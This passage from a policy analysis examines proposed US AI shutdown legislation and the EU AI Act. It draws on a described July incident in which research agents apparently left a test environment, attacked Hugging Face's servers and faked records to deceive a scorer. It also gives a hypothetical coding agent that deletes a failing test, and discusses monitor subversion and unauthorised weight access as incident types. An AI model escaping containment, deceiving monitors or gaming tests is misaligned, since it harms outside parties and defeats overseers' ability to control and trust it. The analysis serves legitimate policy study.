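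- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The examples of lost control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

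Perez criticises the order power for reacting to a completed incident and not to imminent harm. Perez is right about the wording, because the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a supporter of the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But in the draft, a credible risk is the condition for the graduated measures that CISA must consider, not for an order.

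In practice, the difference may be small, because only one of the four incidents requires any harm. If a model hid its actions from a monitor, the Secretary could order a stop the next day, before anyone was hurt. The draft handles such warning signs better than SB 53, which requires an injury. It also handles unanticipated harms fairly well, because officials do not have to predict what a system will do with an unintended goal.

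That flexibility makes the threshold for a covered incident very low. Suppose an office worker asks a coding agent to fix a program, and the agent deletes the failing test instead. The agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal outside any evaluation of the model, and the draft does not require the consequences to be serious. The developer might have to report thousands of such cases, and the Secretary could find a covered incident at will in almost any widely used model. The draft should therefore define loss of control to require both an unintended goal and a risk of serious harm.

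Misuse presents the opposite problem. If a criminal persuades a model to help plan an attack, the model may do exactly what he asks without concealing anything or pursuing a goal of its own. The Secretary might then have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage before acting.

### How an order and an appeal would work

The Secretary would act through CISA's director after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the system's weights and telemetry (the data recorded while it runs), notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other means. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline.

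Perez finds that no other American proposal requires a company to preserve the weights and telemetry when it stops a system. The July investigation depended on such records, but much of its evidence came from the agents' message board. It is unclear whether "telemetry" includes files that agents leave on other machines, and the rules should explicitly cover those files.

A company would have 48 hours after the Secretary issued an order to petition for reconsideration. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have to obey the order while the petition was pending. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the draft does not require the court to decide quickly.

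Only the company can use these procedures. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, could not petition under the bill, even if an order badly hurt its business.

Perez points out that the draft also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restoring a system. Lutnick's June letter also lacked both, which weakened Anthropic's negotiating position. Perez proposes that orders lapse after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and that each order specify what the company must do to resume and who may certify that it has done so.

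A company that breaks the ordinary rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency provisions. The Secretary would first have to give it notice and a hearing. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so a $20 million fine could cost it two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. A hypothetical company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If the order stopped all its sales, paying the fine would be much cheaper than obeying. But the Attorney General could ask a federal court to compel it to obey.

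### The July attack as a test of the bill

Lieu's office says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the July attack and by the government's awkward use of export law in June. Both claims are doubtful on a plain reading of the draft, though no court has interpreted it and lawyers have published little about how it would apply to either case.

| Covered incident | July attack by OpenAI's agents | June bypass of Fable 5's safeguards |
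|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | None known | None known |
| Ten deaths or $100 million of damage | No deaths and no reported damage on that scale | None reported |
| Concealment from a monitor | Arguable, since some agents faked records to deceive a scorer | Unlikely, since people evaded the safeguards |
| Loss of control | Yes, if it happened outside testing | Unlikely, since the model did what its users asked |

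The agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, which was plainly a test. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing that simulates real conditions in a controlled environment and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. OpenAI would struggle to claim the red-teaming exemption for the attack itself, because its agents had left the controlled environment by then and were attacking Hugging Face's real servers.

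But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. OpenAI could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was part of a structured test, ExploitGym, because the agents were still trying to pass it when they broke in. The government could reply that the break-in occurred outside the test because Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of it. The government's reading seems better, since the exemption is presumably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report it. Still, OpenAI's argument is good enough to cause delay in an emergency. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

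The draft might also miss the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to offer it to anyone. The draft covers a company only if it makes "such technology" available to others and earns $500 million from it. If "such technology" means each model separately, OpenAI would have had no duties for the research model. It might have had none for GPT-5.6 Sol either, because that model came out in 2026 and had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. By the same logic, Fable 5 would have been outside the bill in June.

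A court would probably reject a reading that exempted every new model until it had been sold for a full year. On the broader reading, OpenAI qualifies because of its sales of covered AI systems in general, and its duties extend to every covered system it has, released or not. The draft's reference to "a covered technology" of the company supports this reading because it suggests that a company may have several. If Congress wants to include internal models, adding a sentence to the bill would be safer than relying on that inference.

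On the broader readings, a covered incident had certainly occurred by 11 July, when the attack began. The Secretary would have had the power to intervene but no way of knowing that it did. Even after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, nobody in the government knew which company to send an order to. The draft gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the research model.

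The bill might have helped contain the incident between 20 and 29 July, after OpenAI had discovered it, but it would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI would already have had to maintain a way to stop the model, and an order would have required it to confirm the shutdown and submit to an audit. An auditor might have found the leftover version sooner.

The finding by Amazon's researchers in June that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards would probably not have been a covered incident under the draft, so Homeland Security would have had no power to act. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, because the draft does not limit the government's use of export law. To bring such cases under a proper procedure, Congress would have to add dangerous bypasses to the list of incidents and require the government to use the new power instead of export law.

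### Whether Homeland Security should hold the power

The sponsors' strongest point is that no law guarantees a working off switch for the most capable systems. Lieu adds that models now take actions, including financial transactions and cyber operations. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would help American companies sell to cautious customers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is impressive support for requiring the switch, but it doesn't show how many voters want a cabinet secretary to control it.

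Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, opposes the mandate itself. He told Reason that the government very likely could not use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his argument, because an official would first have had to identify the agents' developer.

Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the government requires and stop competing to do better. The criticism applies to the draft, because a company could build an untested switch, declare itself compliant and neglect its monitoring. But before July, OpenAI had no reliable way to find and halt its tests, so even a modest requirement would have raised the standard at a leading company. The remedy is to require regular drills and outside testers too.

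Thierer's comparison with drones is less convincing. He says that years of approvals held back American drone companies while China, with looser rules, came to dominate the market. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require anyone to get approval before releasing a model. Its main everyday burden would be engineering work and incident reports. He is right that American law generally does not govern Chinese systems, though the draft would apply to a foreign company that met its conditions. An order would be harder to enforce against a company with no staff or servers in the United States.

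Thierer's best argument is the danger of misuse. He says that a government kill switch over communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Millions of people use AI models to research and write. Under the draft, after a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend a particular user or pattern of use. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would judge that first and a court would review it later. An official who disliked a company or its customers could probably find some unintended behaviour to cite.

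The existing safeguards against this are weak. The Secretary has to consult two other officials but does not need their agreement, and all three serve the same president. The draft also exempts non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom of information laws. This protects trade secrets and details of security holes, but it would make it harder for the public to detect an unjustified order. Publishing the reasons for each order, with sensitive details removed, would be a reasonable compromise.

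In 2010, members of Congress proposed emergency powers over the internet for severe cyber or national-security crises, which became known as an "internet kill switch". Reason reports that they abandoned the effort partly because people feared for free speech and worried that central control would create a single point of failure. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would be narrower, since it would apply to one company's system rather than the whole internet. But if many hospitals, banks and newspapers relied on that system, both objections would still apply.

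*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the Lawfare article by Frazier and Klaassen, argues that legislators have left "dangerously unclear" who triggers a switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly answers only the first of these questions. It lets CISA decide by rule much of what a switch must be able to shut off, and its loss-of-control clause is too broad to establish when a stop is justified. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could itself cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

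Homeland Security is a defensible choice because its agency CISA already deals with cyberattacks. However, the government's expertise in testing models is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill should require the Secretary of Homeland Security to get that centre's written assessment before issuing the order if there is time, and within a day or two afterwards if not.

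### How courts and agencies have stopped other dangers

Existing American laws divide emergency power between courts and agencies in different ways. Perez notes that a federal workplace inspector who finds workers in imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order if going to court first is impracticable, but the order lasts at most 60 days. The Clean Air Act approach looks better suited to AI because it lets officials act within hours and then requires them to justify a long stop.

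The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a fast order can also have a clear ending. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It let planes already in the air continue to their nearest planned landing. The order gave no return date, and airlines had a long wait. When the agency lifted the ban in November 2020, it published a list of the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again, whereas Anthropic had no such list in June.

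A court can also overturn an order to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one that did the same thing. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico while the dispute continued, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

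The same could happen with an AI order. If one model misbehaved and the Secretary shut down all the company's models, the company could argue that nobody had shown the others to be dangerous. The proportionality requirement would help it in court. But if it won, the Secretary could issue a slightly different order the next morning and shut the models down again. A good statute would require new evidence for a second order after a court had struck down the first.

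Perez also examined how people have stopped harmful AI systems so far. He had two language models, from rival companies, classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and resolved their disagreements himself. In 972 of the 1,213 relevant incidents, nobody stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
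| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off access | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Among the cases where nobody stopped the system, Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 and possible but missing in 632. Of those 632 cases, 506 lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, but cases involving physical harms or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. These findings support both halves of the AI Kill Switch Act, the required capabilities and the power to order a stop, but for agents they support the capabilities more.

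The catalogue contains only incidents that became public, and most were much less serious than the ones the bill is meant for. The two models also agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. Despite these limits, the 340 unused stops are worrying, and they strengthen Vermeer's case for making the people in charge of a switch liable if they fail to use it.

Perez concludes that courts and agencies cope best with large harms that are already visible, and worst with catastrophes that unfold faster than officials can gather evidence. An emergency power speeds up the decision, but officials still have to learn of the danger first.

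### The other bills and their prospects

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from 15 September, addresses part of that earlier problem. According to ITPro, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who promotes the bill, says that agents are running loose in networks where nobody can see them or verify who built them. If the July agents had carried reliable identification, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI that weekend. But NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and an agent hiding from its developer may also hide its identity, so the bill would complement a shutdown power but could not replace one.

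Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. An attempt to fast-track one of them through the Senate failed on 16 September. Senators normally fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single colleague can refuse. If they used that method here, the failure is weak evidence of how a majority would vote. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced the House bill on 24 September and said it was essential that people "remain in control of complex artificial intelligence systems". ITPro treats the two as separate bills, so they may create different powers despite the shared name. Another federal proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence.

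None of these bills had become law by the autumn. On 20 September, the Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) described the AI Kill Switch Act as stalled, and in early October Perez listed it as referred to the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. Sponsors sometimes rescue a stalled bill by attaching it to one Congress has to pass, but the AI measures congressional leaders cleared for this year's defence package deal with chip exports rather than shutdown.

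Any of the bills still pending on 3 January will need a sponsor to reintroduce it in the new Congress, with a new number and another committee referral. Reintroducing the AI Kill Switch Act would give its drafters a chance to rewrite the testing exemption in light of what happened in July.

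## The EU AI Act and the harms it did not foresee

The European Union's AI Act is old enough to show what happens when a law's drafters miss a danger. Congress has not passed a shutdown law, so there is no similar evidence for one. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and helps enforce them, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopted it in June 2024. The original design did not properly cover general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and its bans left out tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. Legislators later filled both gaps, one much faster than the other.

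### A law organised by use

Tasos Stampelos of Mozilla called the Act "predominantly a product safety legislation", according to NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. Under laws of that kind, a manufacturer states what a product is for and the rules follow from the stated purpose. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems in the same way:

- **Banned uses.** These were harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
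- **High-risk uses.** This group included AI in products that already needed outside safety checks, such as medical devices, and uses in eight listed areas, among them hiring, education, policing and border control. Developers would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.
- **Uses that need disclosure.** Chatbots had to identify themselves as machines, and people who published deepfakes had to label them.
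- **Everything else.** The proposal added no duties.

An advantage of a list is that a company could look up its product and find its obligations. The approach fails when a product has no particular purpose. One language model can write poems, sort job applications and explain a tenancy contract. Under the 2021 draft, its developer could have avoided the high-risk duties by selling it without naming a use. A small firm that then built a recruitment tool on the model would have had to meet those duties without the training data or test results needed to do so.

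The drafters had some warning. In June 2020, ten months before the proposal, OpenAI gave selected software developers access to GPT-3, a model that could already do many unrelated language tasks. But few people outside the industry had used it, and writing the whole law around it would have been a bold guess.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

National governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, and an early compromise text would have exempted most of these systems' uses from the law. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, ministers agreed a negotiating position that brought the systems into the law but left the details for the Commission to settle later. Parliament voted in June 2023 for specific duties on the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. By then,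 France and Germany had promising model developers of their own to protect. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

The deal put duties on developers of general-purpose models regardless of how customers used the models. All such developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

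The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that total is:

**training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data**

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with half as many weights would take 6 × 10²⁴ and fall below it.

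The threshold in California's vetoed bill was ten times higher than the EU's, but both measure the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. The EU handles this weakness better because a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

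For harms that nobody listed, the definition of systemic risk matters more than the number. It covers large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says it correctly anticipated agents going rogue, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He is right about the 2024 text, but the 2021 proposal had no such provision. ChatGPT arrived while legislators could still rewrite the bill. If they had finished two years earlier, they would have had to reopen a law that companies were already following.

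### Fake nudes and the limits of a label

The 2024 Act still treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of deception. EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) summarises the rule as a requirement to label the content. A label may help a voter who sees a fake speech, but it does nothing for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her, since they may already know it is fake.

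Legislators had reason to know about the harm. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of the technology to 2017, and in 2019 the research company Deeptrace estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. A separate EU directive of 2024 required member states to criminalise creating and sharing such images in many cases, but it targeted the people who did so, not the companies supplying the tools. Legislators therefore failed more in choosing a remedy than in foreseeing the harm, and better forecasting would not have prevented that failure.

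The change came after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people and caused an international outcry in January 2026. The EU happened to be considering a bill already, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. Members of Parliament pressed for a ban, and the European Union's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), included one. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the regulation the first substantive amendment to the Act.

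| Step | General-purpose models | Tools for fake nudes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of wide use | 30 November 2022 | 2017 |
| Adoption of the rule | 13 June 2024, after 18 months | 8 July 2026, after 8½ to 9½ years |
| Start of the duties | 2 August 2025, after 32 months | 2 December 2026, after about 9 to 10 years |
| Start of the Commission's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026, after 44 months | 2 December 2026, for the systems it supervises |

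The last column gives a range because the starting date is known only to the year. The ban began to apply nearly 30 months after the original Act was adopted and about eleven months after the outcry over Grok. Victims waited nine or ten years, but for most of that time no EU institution was trying to ban the tools. A faster amendment procedure would have saved a few months at most.

### What the new ban covers

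The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not supply a system intended to produce either. It also may not supply a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Users break the rule only if they intend to make the material.

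The cleverest part of the drafting is that it covers foreseeable outcomes. Grok's developer could say that it never intended to sell a nudification tool, but under the new rule it would still have to anticipate requests for nudified images, block them, and correct the system when users find a way round. Parliament does not have to list every route to the harm, because the company has to keep looking for new ones.

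The ban probably does not cover some of the images that prompted it. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, the images that caused the outrage included fakes of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The Omnibus's preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still reachable, UA.News reports, citing the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots built into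 the largest platforms, which should include Grok on X. The missing appointments matter most for the small sites, because national regulators have to deal with most of them.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that being transparent about images, or removing them after the damage was done, was not nearly enough, according to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). The EU had chosen transparency as its remedy in 2024.

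### Updating the Act without rewriting it

The Commission can update some parts of the Act itself through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can use delegated acts to add high-risk uses and to change the threshold for systemic risk. But a new high-risk use must fall within one of the eight areas already listed and be about as dangerous as the uses already there. If a serious danger appears outside those areas, the Commission has to propose an amendment to the Act.

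The European Commission cannot add a ban by delegated act. A ban removes a product from a market of 450 million people, so elected legislators ought to make that decision. However, this also makes the EU's strictest remedy the slowest to update.

To compensate, the Act requires the Commission to review the lists of bans and high-risk uses every year, but the review produces a report and does not itself change the rules. The first was due by August 2025, and the Omnibus proposal three months later still contained no ban on nudification tools. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of Parliament behind the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked tools and perhaps determination. An annual review seems worth having, but in this case it was a scandal that led to the ban.

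Codes of practice are quicker to change. Independent experts wrote the one for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show their compliance with the Act in another way. The code's safety chapter lists four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. This is the closest the EU has come to a duty to look for harms that nobody has listed. The search depends on the developer's diligence, and OpenAI missed warnings for weeks before the July attack.

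### What the Act can switch off

Article 14 requires something close to a literal kill switch. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters for systems that, like some chemical plants, cannot safely lose power. The overseer can press the button whatever has gone wrong, so the provider does not have to predict the fault.

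The duty has two large gaps. It covers only high-risk systems, so a recruitment tool needs a stop function but a general-purpose coding agent does not. It also does not apply yet. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies needed the standards to know what to build, but a basic stop function is one of the easier requirements, and legislators could have kept the original date for it.

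Article 93 gives the Commission a power over general-purpose models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three things that it may ask of a developer "where necessary and appropriate":

1. comply with the Act's duties;
2. reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
3. restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

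The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum for safety failings as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

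The trigger for restricting a model is broad enough to cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but the process looks slow. The Commission would normally ask for information, carry out an evaluation if the answers were inadequate, and talk to the developer before restricting the model. Article 93 sets no timetable for these steps, whereas companies would have to obey the emergency orders in the American bills at once. The process is better suited to a model that has become steadily more dangerous than to an attack that has just begun.

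Evaluation is also a weak point, because the US government could delay the evidence the EU needs to act against an American model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to get access to Mythos for testing after the June order against Anthropic, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again.

### Requests, but no recall

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By early December it had got as far as asking questions, and nobody had reported a restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93.

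The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their agents' attacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Office asked whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

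A legal dispute may decide whether the investigation can go further. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Benifei and three other members of Parliament argue that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected while a developer is testing. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

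The Commission's reading produces a sensible result, because a break-in at another company is no longer just a test, but it is harder to reconcile with the Act's text. The duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and OpenAI's research model was for internal use only. Even if a court accepted that the Act applied, the Commission could hardly withdraw a model that was not on sale. Its case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that was also involved. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extended a month before it confirmed its investigation. The EU could settle this by ending the exemption once a test affects outsiders, as Congress could in the AI Kill Switch Act.

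Staffing also limits the AI Office, which has about 125 people. Benifei thinks that is nowhere near enough. The office has at least opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which are important for unforeseen harms because an engineer inside a company may notice a problem months before an official knows what to ask.

### Whether to predict or to recover

The EU's two omissions fit an old argument about regulating technology. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, the ability to absorb a shock, learn from it and recover. He thought anticipation worked well for dangers that people understood and could predict, but that resilience was better when they did not know what was coming. Money spent guarding against the wrong danger can't be used to deal with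 the one that occurs.

Whether a government should prevent specific harms or build resilience depends on how well it can predict which harm will happen. Suppose exactly one of a hundred equally likely harms will happen, and any of them would cost €100 million. The government can afford either to prevent ten of them completely or to build backups and emergency services that reduce the damage from any of them by 30%. Prevention leaves an expected loss of €90 million, and resilience leaves €70 million. Now suppose experts learn that one of the hundred has an 80% chance of happening. If it is among the ten the government prevents, the expected loss under prevention falls to about €18 million.

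By this reasoning, the EU was right to ban nudification tools and should have done so much earlier, because the danger was well known. The case for a ban in 2021 to prevent a rogue agent would have been much weaker.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, before they can see its effects. By the time the effects are visible, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The talks of 2023 are a fair illustration of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. By then, general-purpose models had clearly become important, and governments with promising developers at home had become reluctant to bind them.

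Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong. He did not conclude that regulators should guess early. A graduated measure with an expiry date meets his test, as does a delegated act that raises or lowers a threshold. A permanent ban on a whole kind of research does not, and neither does making a hospital depend on a single model with no fallback.

### When there is no second attempt

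Wildavsky's strategy depends on surviving the first mistake. The precautionary principle starts from harms that may not be survivable. At a UN conference in 1992, governments agreed in the Rio Declaration that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to human extinction, where "there is no opportunity to learn from errors."

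Suppose one of the hundred harms in the example would kill everyone. If the government knows which one, it seems right to give up a lot of ordinary resilience to prevent it, because reducing the damage by 30% would not be enough. If the government doesn't know, there is only a one in ten chance that its ten preventive measures cover the fatal harm.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also objected that the precautionary principle, applied strictly, forbids every choice, because regulation carries risks too. A government that halts AI research may lose medicines or the tools to defend against somebody else's AI. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot settle what to do. Someone also has to show that the catastrophe is plausible, that the measure would make it less likely, and that the measure would not create a comparable danger.

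Precautions that don't depend on predicting the harm correctly avoid much of this difficulty. A tested shutdown procedure has to be ready beforehand, but it is useful whether an agent is attacking a bank or doing something no one has thought of. The precautionary argument supports this kind of preparation much more strongly than it supports a long list of bans.

### Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics

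The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known recent case for resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations adopted them slowly. They expect the same of AI, so they think society will have time to respond. They oppose drastic measures based on speculative catastrophes, especially attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger defences and more research into the risks. They also accept technical controls such as fail-safes and circuit breakers, which they treat as normal engineering.

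The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees mainly about speed. Its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that people are already taking up AI unusually fast, and that systems able to do AI research could improve quickly inside a laboratory even if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt them. If so, society would not get the decades it needs to adapt.

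The attack on Hugging Face supports each side on a different point. No customer had adopted the research model, so slow adoption did not protect anyone from it. This seriously weakens the view that a technology does damage only as it spreads through the economy. But Hugging Face recovered within days, before anyone in government had acted, which is how Wildavsky said resilience would work. One company's recovery from a theft of code is still little evidence of how well resilience would work in a catastrophe.

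The two camps disagree less about policy than the titles suggest. In November 2025, members of both published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting were worthwhile, and that governments should watch for a sudden, secret acceleration of AI research inside a company. They still disagree about how likely such an acceleration is, and therefore about how much a government should give up now to prevent it.

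### What each legal tool can reach

The EU's tools do unequally well against new harms, new routes to known harms, and people the rule does not cover.

| Legal tool | A harm on no list | A known harm by a new route | Someone the rule did not cover | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Not until legislators amend the Act | Yes, if the ban describes the result and not the method | Any supplier or user in the EU, if a regulator can reach them | About 11 months from the outcry over Grok |
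| High-risk list | Only within the eight areas | Yes, if the Commission adds the use | Any supplier of a listed use | At least three months for a delegated act |
| Systemic-risk duties | Yes, if the developer looks for it | Yes | The Commission can designate smaller models | Continuous |
| Stop function (Article 14) | Yes, if the overseer notices | Yes | No, only high-risk systems | Immediate, from December 2027 at the earliest |
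| Restriction or recall (Article 93) | Yes, if the risk is systemic | Yes, though lawyers dispute escapes from tests | Not copies on other people's machines | Unknown |
| Liability | Yes, after the damage | Yes | Anyone a court can reach who is able to pay | Often years |

The EU shelved its planned rules on AI liability, which would have made it easier for victims to win damages. That was a mistake if legislators expect to miss more harms, since liability does not depend on listing harms in advance. A revised product liability law, which covers software and takes effect on 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap.

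Broad wording covers new harms and new routes reasonably well, though companies lose some certainty. It does much less about people the law can't reach. Someone who runs a modified open-weight model from a country that ignores EU law has no stop function to maintain and no reason to fear Article 93. The nudification sites that stayed online on 2 December raise the same problem, even though the Act now explicitly lists the harm. That day the Commission turned to companies it could reach, using a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps out of their stores, search results and social networks.

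## Bans on one named danger, from blinding lasers to superintelligence

The EU banned nudification tools years after people had begun using them. Governments have occasionally acted sooner. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons when the first models were about to go on sale. The United States and China have said that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and no country has publicly handed that decision to a machine. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most mental work. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, superintelligence does not exist, and experts have not agreed on a test for recognising it.

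### A weapon banned before armies used it

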